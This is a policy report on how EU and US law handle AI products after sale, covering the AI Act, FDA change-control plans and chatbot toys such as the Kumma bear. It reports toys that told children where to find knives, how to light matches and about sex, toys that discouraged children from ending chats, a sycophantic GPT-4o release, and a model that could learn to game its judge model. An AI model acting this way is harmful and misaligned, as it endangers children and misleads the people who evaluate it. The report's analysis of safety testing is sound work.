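What the AI Act adds for a wearable depends on the feature. Software that detects an irregular heartbeat has a medical purpose, and the Medical Device Regulation requires an outside check for most software that supports diagnosis. An exercise counter in the same watch has no medical purpose, so the AI Act would not require its maker to monitor the kind of shift that researchers found after Apple Watch upgrades.

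Under the Commission's draft, AI supplied as a software update or remote service can also be high-risk. A watch sold as a fitness tracker could therefore gain a high-risk system two years later if its maker adds a heartbeat detector through an update.

The draft gives lane assistance in cars as an example of a safety component, because a malfunction could steer the car into a collision. Vehicle law was already in Section B. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, such laws are expected to adopt requirements matching Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, which deal mainly with how companies design and document a system. Carmakers' duties after sale will therefore continue to come from vehicle rules such as UN Regulation 156.

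These classifications could still change. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the draft predates the Omnibus. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software.

### Duties after sale

If the bear is high-risk and the duties have started, its maker must run a post-market monitoring system. *Chapter IX* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines this as all the activities by which a provider collects and reviews experience of its AI in use to identify any need for corrective or preventive action. The Act requires the maker to collect this experience actively and systematically, which goes further than the reporting duty in the Cyber Resilience Act.

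The maker must describe its monitoring system in a plan, which might state how many conversations staff will review and which complaints they will investigate. If product law already requires monitoring, as it does for medical devices, the maker can add the AI elements to its existing plan. The Commission was due to issue a binding template by 2 February 2026. The Omnibus instead requires it to issue guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, so makers have no official template yet.

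A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The maker must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. For the bear, the log could record the model version, the instructions in use and whether the filter blocked a reply. It need not contain everything a child says. These records would help engineers find out which change caused a fault, but without the conversation they might not be able to reproduce the answer about matches.

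The Act also requires the maker and its model provider to have a written agreement that sets out the information, technical access and other assistance the maker needs to comply. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

If the maker has reason to believe the bear breaks the Act's rules, it must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall the bear, as appropriate. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 20 AI Act Corrective actions and duty of information*, the maker must then inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers, importers and its authorised representative. Families, who are not deployers, would have to rely on the notice rules in the General Product Safety Regulation.

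If the bear presents a risk, the maker must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities. The maker has a separate duty to report serious incidents, which are those that lead, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. Because indirect harm counts, the maker would probably have to report a serious burn that a child suffered by following the bear's advice, but it would not have to report a dangerous answer that the child ignored.

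The maker must report harm as soon as it establishes a link to the AI, or a reasonable likelihood of one. According to Secure Privacy, it has at most 15 days in general, 10 days for a death and two days for widespread or severe incidents. Makers of medical wearables report physical harm under the medical device rules instead, and the AI Act only adds a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights.

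After an incident, the maker must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. This could conflict with the duty to correct a fault immediately. A maker can reduce the problem by saving a copy of the faulty version before sending the fix, but it cannot save a model that runs on a provider's servers, and the provider might retire that model during the investigation.

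On 26 September 2025, the European Commission announced draft guidance on incident reports and a reporting form (*AI Act*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, but no final version appears to have come out.

National authorities can investigate any AI system that seems to pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If they find that it breaks the Act, they can order the maker to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days at most. If the maker does not act, they can restrict or withdraw the system themselves. They can also demand action on a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous, which could matter for a toy bear that passed every test before sale.

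The Omnibus gave the EU's AI Office sole authority over many systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, except for AI in products on the Act's list. National authorities would therefore supervise the bear even if its maker had also built its underlying model, while the AI Office would supervise the model itself.

### The new timetable

| Date | What starts to apply |
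|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans on AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most duties to tell people about AI |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk AI under Annex III, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
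| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the article on incident reporting, because the Omnibus did not postpone that article. The Omnibus did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so the most sensible reading is that makers have no high-risk incidents to report until those rules apply.

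The AI Act also lets a maker keep selling a product without meeting the high-risk duties if at least one identical unit lawfully reached the EU market before the relevant date. A toy bear first sold in July 2028 could still be exempt in 2032. The Cyber Resilience Act is stricter because its starting date applies to each unit rather than each model. The AI Act's exemption ends if the maker significantly changes the system's design, so makers have a reason to avoid large changes, even ones that would make the product safer.

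### What already applies to ordinary devices

Other parts of the Act can apply to a smart speaker or a pair of smart glasses even if it is not high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, including harmful manipulation and harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age. A toy that used a child's attachment to push them into dangerous behaviour could break these rules. A toy that gave one bad answer about matches probably would not, because the bans concern AI that distorts a person's behaviour. The Act also bans emotion recognition in educational institutions, except for medical and safety reasons, so a toy bear that detects moods could be lawful at home but illegal in a nursery school.

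The AI Act's newest ban creates a duty that continues after sale. It applies to smart glasses that can edit photographs if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use them to make intimate images of someone without that person's consent, and the maker lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must also correct misuse that people observe or report. The law firm Cooley notes that systems already on the market are not exempt.

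Makers must also ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A five-year-old may not realise that a talking bear uses AI, even if a parent does, so the maker would be wise to have the bear say so aloud. Another rule requires machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text, and its wording seems broad enough to include a toy's artificial voice. Systems sold before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply.

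The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on those models information about what the models can and cannot do. This should help a toy maker choose and test a model. But the Act sets no minimum notice period for retiring a model, so it would not have given toy makers more time to replace GPT-4o.

### Was the delay justified?

The main argument for the delay is that makers lacked the standards needed to show compliance. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, only in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Many national authorities and assessment bodies were not ready either. A toy maker could not use the self-assessment option without the full set of standards,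 and might have had trouble finding anyone to carry out the outside check.

The AI Act's requirements can overlap with existing product laws. A maker of medical wearables already has to monitor its products and report incidents, and a second set of procedures could add paperwork without making anyone safer. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where product laws that protect people at least as well can apply instead of AI Act duties.

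The argument against the delay is that companies will keep selling AI devices in the meantime, and the exemption for existing models can make a one-year delay last much longer. Even with the delay, the duties could start before the standards are ready, because Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. According to Cuatrecasas, the Commission had proposed starting the duties only after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, subject to final deadlines. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, however.

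The case for delay is strongest for requirements such as accuracy and robustness, where makers need an agreed way to test a model. It is weaker for duties after sale, because a company can record its model versions or report that a child has been burned without a technical standard. Lawmakers could have started a basic reporting duty earlier for a short list of products, such as toys with chatbots, and left the design requirements until 2028. The General Product Safety Regulation already requires reports of serious accidents, but the delay postpones the duties to monitor and keep logs, which could help makers find a dangerous model before anyone gets hurt.

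## Can a model change be approved before it is made?

A safety approval covers one version of a product, but makers retrain their models. In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before it releases a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This stops careless updates from reaching patients, but it can also leave a known fault in place while the FDA reviews the application. When Apple applied to sell a feature that warns Apple Watch wearers of possible high blood pressure, the FDA took 202 days to decide, from 21 February to 11 September 2025. That review was for a new feature, and reviewing a revised model might take less time.

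More than 1,500 AI medical devices had FDA authorisation by June 2026, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after sale. Their models generally stay locked after authorisation, but drift can reduce their accuracy.

In December 2022, Congress wrote another route into law, the predetermined change control plan. The maker uses its application to describe future changes and the tests each one must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can later release those changes without applying again. By contrast, carmakers under UN Regulation 156 assess each update when they make it.

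### The three parts of a plan

The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It has the same three parts as the FDA's December 2024 version, which explains them in detail. The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan is. If a maker departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can go to court to stop sales.

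The first part, the description of modifications, lists the planned changes. The FDA recommends keeping the list to a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. The description should state how often updates will come, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every device will get the same update. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. Developers must not have access to the test data, because a model tuned to that data would score well without being better. The maker sets the pass mark in advance. If a new version fails and the maker cannot resolve the failure, it must record the result and not release the change.

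The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the version it replaces. If each update were compared only with the previous version and could lose two percentage points of accuracy, five updates could lose ten.

In the third part, the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, the effect of one change on another, and the effect of all of them together.

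The FDA reads a plan strictly, as one of its hypothetical examples shows. A hospital monitor detects when a patient becomes unstable, and its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. The retrained model turns out to predict instability before it starts. This is an improvement, but the maker needs a new authorisation to offer it because the plan has no method for testing predictions.

### Apple's blood pressure warnings

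The Apple Watch feature is a consumer product with an authorised plan. It uses the watch's optical pulse sensor to look for patterns that suggest high blood pressure over 30-day periods. According to the summary the FDA (2025) published with its decision, 1,863 people in a study provided enough data. The feature warned 41.2% of those with high blood pressure (its sensitivity) and gave no warning to 92.3% of those without it (its specificity).

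The plan lets Apple retrain the model, change how it processes the pulse signal, add demographic data, alter the rule for sending a warning and reduce the amount of data a warning requires. Apple must lock each version before release, so the model cannot keep learning while people use it. Apple must also update the instructions to describe each change and how the company tested it.

Participants wear one watch if Apple is changing only the software. If Apple is also moving the feature to new hardware, they wear two, one on each wrist, and swap them on day 15 so that differences between wrists do not distort the comparison. In both tests, Apple has to show that the new version is "non-inferior" to the first release, meaning it is not worse by more than a set margin.

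The public summary does not give the margins. Suppose the plan allowed a loss of up to three points in sensitivity, and a new version scored one point lower than the first release. If the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 0.5, the version would pass. If a smaller study gave an interval from a loss of four points to a gain of two, the version would fail, because the data could not rule out a loss of more than three points. A maker therefore cannot get a version through by running a study too small to detect a problem.

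The margin for specificity needs to be tighter. Even a two-point fall, from 92.3% to 90.3%, would raise the number of false warnings from 77 to 97 per 1,000 people without high blood pressure, an increase of 26%.

The summary also has no rule for returning to an earlier version. The guidance only recommends that makers state whether they will have criteria or a plan for doing so, where applicable. A sensible rule would be hard to write, because Apple does not know which wearers have high blood pressure and can count only the warnings. In a population like the one in the study, where 31.4% had high blood pressure, the same fall in specificity would raise total warnings from about 182 to 196 per 1,000 users, or by 7.5%. That would trigger a return if the threshold were a 5% rise in warnings, but not if it were 10%. Even with the lower threshold, Apple would have to wait the 30 days the feature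 needs to assess each wearer, and compare warnings with those from watches still on the old version in case blood pressure had risen with the season.

The summary mentions a comparison only with the first release. If an update raised sensitivity to 50%, a later one could apparently lower it to 41% and still pass. Wearers would lose the improvement, although the feature would still be as good as the version the FDA first authorised.

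### How many makers use plans, and what they disclose

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI medical devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

A review of devices authorised in 2024, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found plans for 28 of 168, or 16.7%. That is hard to reconcile with the first study's count, which would leave only 15 for 2023 and 2025 combined. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counts 22 in 2025 in radiology alone. Poor records may be part of the reason. For nine of the 34 radiology devices with plans, the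 FDA's database did not match the device's own summary, and the researchers had to decide between them.

In every count, most devices have no plan, but the reason is unclear. Dabek and colleagues found the route generally accessible to makers with different levels of experience and concluded that unidentified barriers remain. Some makers may not intend to retrain their models. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) noted that little was known about how often makers update AI medical devices.

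Public summaries leave out much of what a patient or doctor would need to judge a plan. In the study by Dabek and colleagues, 90% of summaries listed the planned changes and 83% described a protocol, but only 72% covered both of these as well as the impact assessment and how the maker would notify users. The radiology plans scored five out of eight on average for disclosure. None of their public summaries described continuous monitoring or how far performance would have to fall to trigger retraining. The FDA reviews the full plan and may have seen these details, but outsiders cannot check whether a maker is keeping to limits that are missing from the public summary.

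### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has a similar exception. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but a change does not count as substantial if the maker planned it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. "We may improve the model" would allow almost any change, while an assessor could check a promise to retrain only on data from the same sensor and to lose at most one percentage point of specificity.

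In the US, the FDA reviews every plan. Under the EU's AI Act, whoever carries out the first assessment reviews the plan, and for some products that can be the maker itself. The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no direct equivalent of the AI Act's "substantial modification", so the maker of a heartbeat detector may have to assess the same update under two different tests.

### Three meanings of "substantial"

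Two other EU laws use the same term for different purposes. Under the AI Act, a modification is substantial if the maker did not plan it at the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a change is substantial if it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. According to the recitals, an update that increases the cybersecurity risk can be substantial even if the maker foresaw it. A security patch that reduces the risk and doesn't change the intended purpose is not substantial.

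The revised Product Liability Directive, which uses the term "substantial modification" in deciding compensation, first applies the threshold set by the relevant product safety rules. If those rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial when it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

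Suppose a talking bear with high-risk AI first goes on sale in 2029. Later that year, the company that supplies its language model retires that model, and the toy maker switches to a new one. The new model is more willing to explain how to strike a match, so the bear no longer meets the accuracy and safety levels in its first assessment. The switch is a substantial modification under the AI Act if the maker had not planned it. It is probably not one under the Cyber Resilience Act, because the bear connects to the same servers and is no easier to attack.

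If the bear's AI were not high-risk, the same switch would require no new assessment under the AI Act. It could still count as a substantial modification under the Product Liability Directive's own test, because the bear's performance has changed and the risk to children has increased. The table compares this switch with two others.

| New model for the bear | AI Act, if high-risk | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
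|---|---|---|---|
| Planned, and passes the agreed tests | No | No, if security is unaffected | Probably not |
| Unplanned, and gives more dangerous answers | Yes | Probably not | Probably yes |
| Planned, but also lets the bear control the lights, giving attackers a new way in | No, if the first assessment covered it | Probably yes | Depends on whether courts treat the Cyber Resilience Act as a product safety rule |

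A maker therefore needs to record separate answers for each law before it replaces a model.

### What a plan cannot cover

Plans work well for improvements that a maker can foresee. The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease, has used one. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated model had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, and the maker had to confirm that the new model was no worse for subgroups of patients. Setting the tests in advance saves time and stops a maker from choosing whichever test makes the new model look best.

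But a fixed test can only detect the faults its designers thought of. A plan that relied on OpenAI's standard tests, for example, would have allowed the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Correcting an unforeseen fault can also take longer, because the fix may be outside the maker's plan too.

Conversation is particularly hard to test against a fixed pass mark, because someone has to judge each reply. Makers increasingly give that job to another language model. In a 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggests that makers could rerun benchmark tests after modifying a generative AI device, and asks how to evaluate a machine that supervises another. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans sets no standard for validating judge models, and proposes that when one selects an update, the maker should also document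 an independent clinical evaluation. That would slow updates down, but without it a maker could end up with a model that is better at getting high scores from the judge model than at helping patients.

Plans also depend on the maker controlling the model. Apple can lock each version because it trains its own models. A company that rents a model can keep a version only until the provider retires it. The company could try to write a plan allowing any replacement that passes its tests, but the FDA wants plans to describe specific changes. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* also says that a plan does not permit unrestricted model replacement.

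The company might then need a new authorisation, and could be unable to get it in time. The three months' notice for GPT-4o was less than half the time the FDA took to review Apple's feature. If a medical device's model were withdrawn with the same notice, and the review took as long as Apple's, the old model would disappear almost four months before the maker could switch the device to a new one. To keep the device working in the meantime, the maker would need a contract that keeps the old model available until the review ends, or a model it can run on its own servers.

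## What happens when the model misbehaves but nothing is physically broken?

In November 2025, a teddy bear called Kumma became the best-known faulty AI toy, although its microphone, speaker and battery all worked. FoloToy sold the bear for $99 with OpenAI's GPT-4o as its default model. The fault lay entirely in the bear's replies, so FoloToy could correct it remotely. It was much less clear whether any American safety rule required a correction, or required anyone to tell the families who owned the bear.

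### The Kumma bear

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested chatbot toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the first of the US PIRG Education Fund's annual toy reports to cover them. Kumma, a chatbot bear, told the researchers where to find knives and matches, explained how to strike a match, and talked about sex at length. When the researchers raised one sexual topic, the bear would add new ones in growing detail, according to a passage quoted in SAN's *Dangerous imported AI toys on the market this holiday season*. A filter that checks only the user's questions would have missed those additions, because they came from the model.

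Kumma was the worst case, but other toys had problems too. An extract in FlowingData (2025) describes guardrails that varied between toys and sometimes broke down entirely. When the researchers said they had to go, two of the toys sometimes discouraged them from leaving.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy one day after the report, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, an Ars Technica article. FoloToy paused sales of its AI toy Kumma, then of its other AI toys, and announced a safety audit of the whole range. It resumed sales about a week later, saying it had strengthened its filters and deployed new safety rules through its cloud system.

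Futurism then reported that FoloToy's website offered owners a choice of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models. If so, OpenAI had presumably restored the company's access, but the terms are not public. A December article in Ars Technica describes Kumma as back on sale and no longer giving advice about matches. FoloToy seems to have changed the model and the filters at about the same time, so nobody outside the company can tell which change helped. It has not published the tests behind its week-long audit, which could have covered thousands of simulated conversations or only the questions in PIRG's report.

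OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy's account was probably the only step that immediately affected bears already in people's homes. A bear that reached GPT-4o through that account would have lost the model, and then either stopped talking or used whatever substitute FoloToy supplied. The pause in sales did not affect these bears. The new filters should have reached them, because the filters run on servers that old and new bears share.

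There is no public sign that FoloToy wrote to owners, offered them refunds or told them to put the bear away during the audit. A notice would have been useful even if new filters completely fixed the software, because a child who had already heard the bear explain how to strike a match might remember it. Parents who knew about the fault could move the matches and talk to the child.

Some press reports, such as SAN's, described Kumma as "recalled", but no legal recall appears to have taken place. FoloToy's pause was a temporary withdrawal, because the company stopped new sales but did not offer existing owners a remedy or ask them to return the bear. Calling it a recall could do some harm, since parents may assume that somebody is contacting the owners.

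### The retest a year later

PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 report, published in mid-November. The table gives the main results for six of them, as reported by Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) and Giella.

| Toy | What PIRG found in 2026 |
|---|---|
| FoloToy Kumma | Cut off inappropriate conversations, even in longer chats |
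| Alilo Smart AI Bunny | Gave sexually explicit answers for the second year, and directions to knives, bleach, batteries and plastic bags |
| GoLabs AI Panda | Gave sexually explicit answers, a ten-point list of places to find knives, and steps for lighting a match |
| Miko 3 | Protested less than before when researchers ended a conversation, and let them disable the chatbot |
| Curio Grok | Listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on |
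| Ropet Kamomo | Did the same, and took photographs in a mode meant to prevent this |

The bunny and the panda both became less reliable as conversations went on. The panda warned about burns before explaining how to light a match. A safety checker that gives credit for cautious language could approve that reply, even though the warning doesn't make the instructions any harder for a five-year-old to follow.

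Alilo had also had a year's notice. After PIRG's 2025 tests, the company told NBC News it was conducting "a rigorous and detailed review". PIRG concluded in 2026 that whatever fix Alilo had made was insufficient. Only Alilo's version records could show whether it changed nothing, added a filter that works only in short conversations, or fixed the bunny and then lost the improvement when it changed models.

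The contrast between Kumma and the bunny is the closest thing to public evidence on whether such faults can be repaired. It suggests that they can, at least for the subjects PIRG tests, and that a company's promise to review a toy is a poor guide to whether it has repaired it. The contrast doesn't establish that FoloToy improved because OpenAI cut it off, since it involves only two companies and FoloToy had also received far more bad publicity.

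PIRG's method limits what anyone can conclude. The testers were adults who deliberately raised dangerous subjects, which helps show what a toy can say but is a poor way to estimate how often it would say it to a child. PIRG also ran no controlled comparison, such as repeating the same conversations on Kumma's old and new software. FoloToy knew which subjects PIRG had tried in 2025, so Kumma might do well on those and badly on others.

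The failures are stronger evidence than the passes. One explicit reply proves that a toy can give one. But if researchers held 20 long conversations with a toy bear and all of them ended safely, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of such conversations go wrong. To bring that figure below 1%, they would need about 300 conversations without a failure, for each toy and each version of its software.

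Common Sense Media tested three toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, and judged 27% of their outputs unsuitable for children. The subjects included drugs, sex and risky activities (Carley, 2026, *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*). Testers look for trouble, so the figure does not mean that a family would find a quarter of replies unsuitable. It also combines replies of very different seriousness.

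Common Sense Media rated the overall risk "unacceptable". Klein (2026) reports in *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* that the group advised keeping the toys away from children under 5 and using "extreme caution" between 6 and 13. The advice rests on more than the 27%, because the group also objects to the toys' effects on privacy, attachment and development, and a better filter would not resolve those objections.

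### Why the US safety agency stays out

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees toy safety in the United States, but its leadership considers most of these faults outside its responsibility. In *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026), a speech at the Toy Fair trade show on 16 February, Feldman said the agency protects people from physical injury and is "not a content regulator". He said it has neither the authority nor the means to evaluate mental, emotional or psychological harm. He also excluded physical harm unless it is "proximately caused by a product's physical characteristics or operation".

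Feldman's main argument was that the agency has always taken "injury" to mean physical injury, and that a wider reading would risk exceeding the limits set by Congress. He added that other frameworks already exist, including the children's privacy law COPPA, and that the agency's injury data contained no evidence that AI in toys had hurt a child. He also cited the administration's policy of avoiding rules that needlessly slow AI development.

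The legal argument is reasonable but not conclusive. The Consumer Product Safety Act defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness, without specifying that the injury or illness must be physical. A future Commission could argue that a diagnosed anxiety disorder is an illness, though a court might well disagree, given the agency's history. Feldman's practical point is stronger, because staff who test batteries and small parts are poorly equipped to decide which conversations harm a seven-year-old.

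His other reasons are weaker. COPPA doesn't prohibit a toy from telling a child where the bleach is, and the lack of recorded injuries means little because emergency-room notes rarely include what a toy said.

PIRG complains that these toys run on models meant for adults. Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a child advocacy group, lists other harms in a statement quoted by OPB, including false trust and less time with other people. These harms can all occur without an injury that a hospital would record.

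Senators have made a similar case, but mostly to others. Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to toy makers in December 2025 to ask about their safeguards, and Kirsten Gillibrand wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2026. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices before anyone is hurt, but under its 1980 policy on unfairness, emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair. A deception case is more promising, because a company would have trouble defending an advertisement that a toy is safe for three-year-olds if it knew from two years of tests that the toy gives sexual advice.

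Feldman wants the industry to write its own standards through the committee responsible for ASTM F963, the American toy standard. Updates to that standard can become mandatory under federal law, so if the committee added a test for dangerous advice, it could in principle become mandatory too. But Feldman asked for standards consistent with the agency's reading of its powers, so a test for sexual content would probably remain voluntary even if the committee adopted one.

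### Where advice about matches falls

Advice on lighting a match is the hardest case for Feldman's position, because a burn is a physical injury. The dispute is over whether the bear's reply was the "proximate" cause, meaning a cause close enough to the harm to carry legal responsibility for it. After the bear replies, a child still has to find matches, which are a separate product, and strike one before getting burned.

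If "physical" in Feldman's phrase applies to both "characteristics" and "operation", the bear falls outside the agency's authority, because its fur, battery and movement burned no one. If "operation" has its ordinary meaning, the bear may fall within that authority, because talking is part of how it operates. The maker should also expect a young child to follow a favourite toy's instructions.

Existing rules lend some support to the wider reading. The CPSC's regulations recognise that a product can be defective because of its instructions. If a toy came with a leaflet showing a five-year-old how to light a match, the agency would be unlikely to ignore it just because the leaflet itself is physically harmless. The comparison is imperfect, since those regulations mainly cover instructions for using the product, and the bear's advice is about something else. Still, it would be odd to treat printed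 advice as a possible defect but exclude spoken advice.

In December 2021, before toys had language models, a ten-year-old American girl asked Alexa, the assistant on an Amazon smart speaker, for a challenge. According to BBC News, Alexa suggested plugging a phone charger halfway into a socket and touching a penny to the exposed prongs, a challenge it had found on a website. The girl's mother was in the room, and nobody was hurt. Amazon said it had corrected the error as soon as it became aware of it.

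The speaker was working normally, and any injury would have come from the socket. Amazon could correct the answer on its servers, so owners had nothing to install. But the public learned of the fault because the mother posted about it. If the girl had been alone and ignored the suggestion, there might have been no complaint, correction or record. Correcting one answer also may not stop an assistant from finding the same challenge on another site.

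Makers should not rely on the narrow reading. Feldman reminded his audience that companies which receive reports of harm must report them to the agency under section 15. A maker that learned of a burn linked to its toy's advice would take a considerable risk if it kept quiet because it expected to win an argument about proximate cause.

### What other companies and the states can do

With the CPSC uninvolved, most of the pressure has come from other companies. A model provider can act fastest, but it has to know which products use its models. In *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, da Costa describes a March 2026 PIRG report that found more than 20 children's toys running on ChatGPT models meant for adults, despite OpenAI's policies. Developers needed little more than an email address and a credit card to get access, and PIRG's researchers built their own teddy bear chatbots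 in 15 minutes.

A toy maker that loses one provider can also switch to another, whose model may have weaker guardrails. A cut-off therefore works best if the provider sets conditions for restoring access, such as an independent test of long conversations. The terms of FoloToy's return are not public, so other toy makers cannot learn from them what OpenAI expects.

Shops acted more slowly but eventually more broadly. Belsky (2026) reports in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had removed the products PIRG had flagged by 21 November 2026. Two days later, a coalition of more than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of all chatbot toys for children under 16 until independent tests showed they were safe. Amazon first replied that it required sellers to obey the law. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Amazon Removing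 AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* that by 2 December the company was well on the way to removing most of the category.

The toys Amazon removed included some that PIRG and NBC News had tested. NBC had gotten one of them, a plush cat from Contixo, to describe historical atrocities in graphic detail. Franz told Giella that Amazon had missed a few toys and that eBay had not followed Amazon's example.

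Removing a whole category penalizes makers whose repairs worked along with those that did nothing. Amazon's requirement for prior approval could restore the incentive to repair, but only if brands know what they have to show. Franz has asked Amazon to make the process transparent.

Shops also depend on what sellers tell them. The coalition found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, priced from $29 to $499. Many listings promoted a toy for children as young as 3 while giving its age range as 16 to 18. One plush bunny for ages 3 and up could connect to ChatGPT, whose terms set a minimum age of 13.

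None of this helps families who already own a toy very much. The coalition had requested refunds for them, but Amazon's public replies dealt with approval and listings. In January 2025, the CPSC did order Amazon to notify buyers and provide refunds for more than 400,000 hazardous items that other companies had sold on its site, including carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound. Amazon challenged the order in court. To issue a similar order for a chatbot toy, the agency would have to accept that the toy's hazard is physical.

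Delisting Alilo's bunny may change little for people who already own one. Its chatbot costs $4.99 a month, so the company can keep earning money from bunnies that shops no longer sell. Alilo could also switch the chatbot off for every subscriber in a day and refund the unused part of the subscription, which would be far simpler than collecting the toys.

California has gone furthest in law. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 867, the four-year moratorium on certain chatbot toys for children under 16, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. State Senator Steve Padilla, who introduced the bill, called it a pause to give time to work out proper protections. On 24 November, New York's governor signed that state's ban, and a Pennsylvania bill proposed a three-year moratorium.

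SB 867 restricts supply, so it is not a recall. A family that buys a bear in December 2026 can keep using it in January, and the moratorium gives them no refund. It is less clear whether a monthly subscription for a toy already at home would count as a sale. The age limit also gives sellers a reason to use the labelling that the coalition found on Amazon, although a toy that looks and talks like a toddler's companion would be hard to pass off as a product for 16-year-olds.

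The moratorium could make toys already sold less safe. A company that cannot sell new toys in its largest markets has less money to maintain filters for the old ones, and it may run out altogether, as the maker of the children's robot Moxie did. Legislators could have avoided this by requiring makers to keep safety measures running, or to offer a refund, for as long as the conversation service continues.

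Limits on chatbot sessions, another Californian measure, may suit the fault better. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes them as part of a set of child safety bills that Newsom signed in September. Since guardrails tend to fail late in a conversation, ending it early would prevent some failures whatever the cause. A toy maker could do this with a server setting that clears the conversation every ten minutes. The bear would lose its place in a long story, but most parents would probably accept that.

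### Mental health in EU product law

European law has no equivalent of Feldman's restriction to physical injury. The General Product Safety Regulation protects consumers' "health and safety" without defining health as physical. Its recitals cite the World Health Organization's definition of health, which includes mental and social well-being. They also mention the risk that connected products pose to children's mental health. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties by themselves.

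The duty to report accidents is narrower in practice. It covers injuries, other damage to the body, illnesses and chronic health effects. It might cover an anxiety disorder that a child developed after months with a manipulative toy, but probably not a week of nightmares.

Toys also have their own law, the current Toy Safety Directive, under which a toy must not endanger the safety or health of users when they use it as intended or in a foreseeable way, "bearing in mind the behaviour of children". That wording makes the match case much easier than in the United States, because children foreseeably do what a favourite toy suggests. An authority could therefore treat the advice as a danger before anyone got burned. However, the directive's detailed requirements cover things such as small parts, chemicals and flammability, so a maker can meet them all without testing any of the toy's conversations.

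The Toy Safety Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2025/2509, replaces the directive on 1 August 2030. The maker's safety assessment for a digitally connected toy will then have to consider risks to children's mental health where appropriate, so a maker could no longer argue that such risks belong to another field of law. If a toy proved unsafe, the maker would have to correct, withdraw or recall it.

| What the toy does | CPSC, on Feldman's reading | EU product safety law |
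|---|---|---|
| Overheats and burns a child | Covered | Covered |
| Explains how to light a match | Disputed, even if a child is burned | Covered, because children may foreseeably follow the advice |
| Talks to a child about sex | Not covered | Arguable now, with a firmer basis from August 2030 |
| Discourages a child from ending a conversation | Not covered | Arguable now, with a firmer basis from August 2030 |

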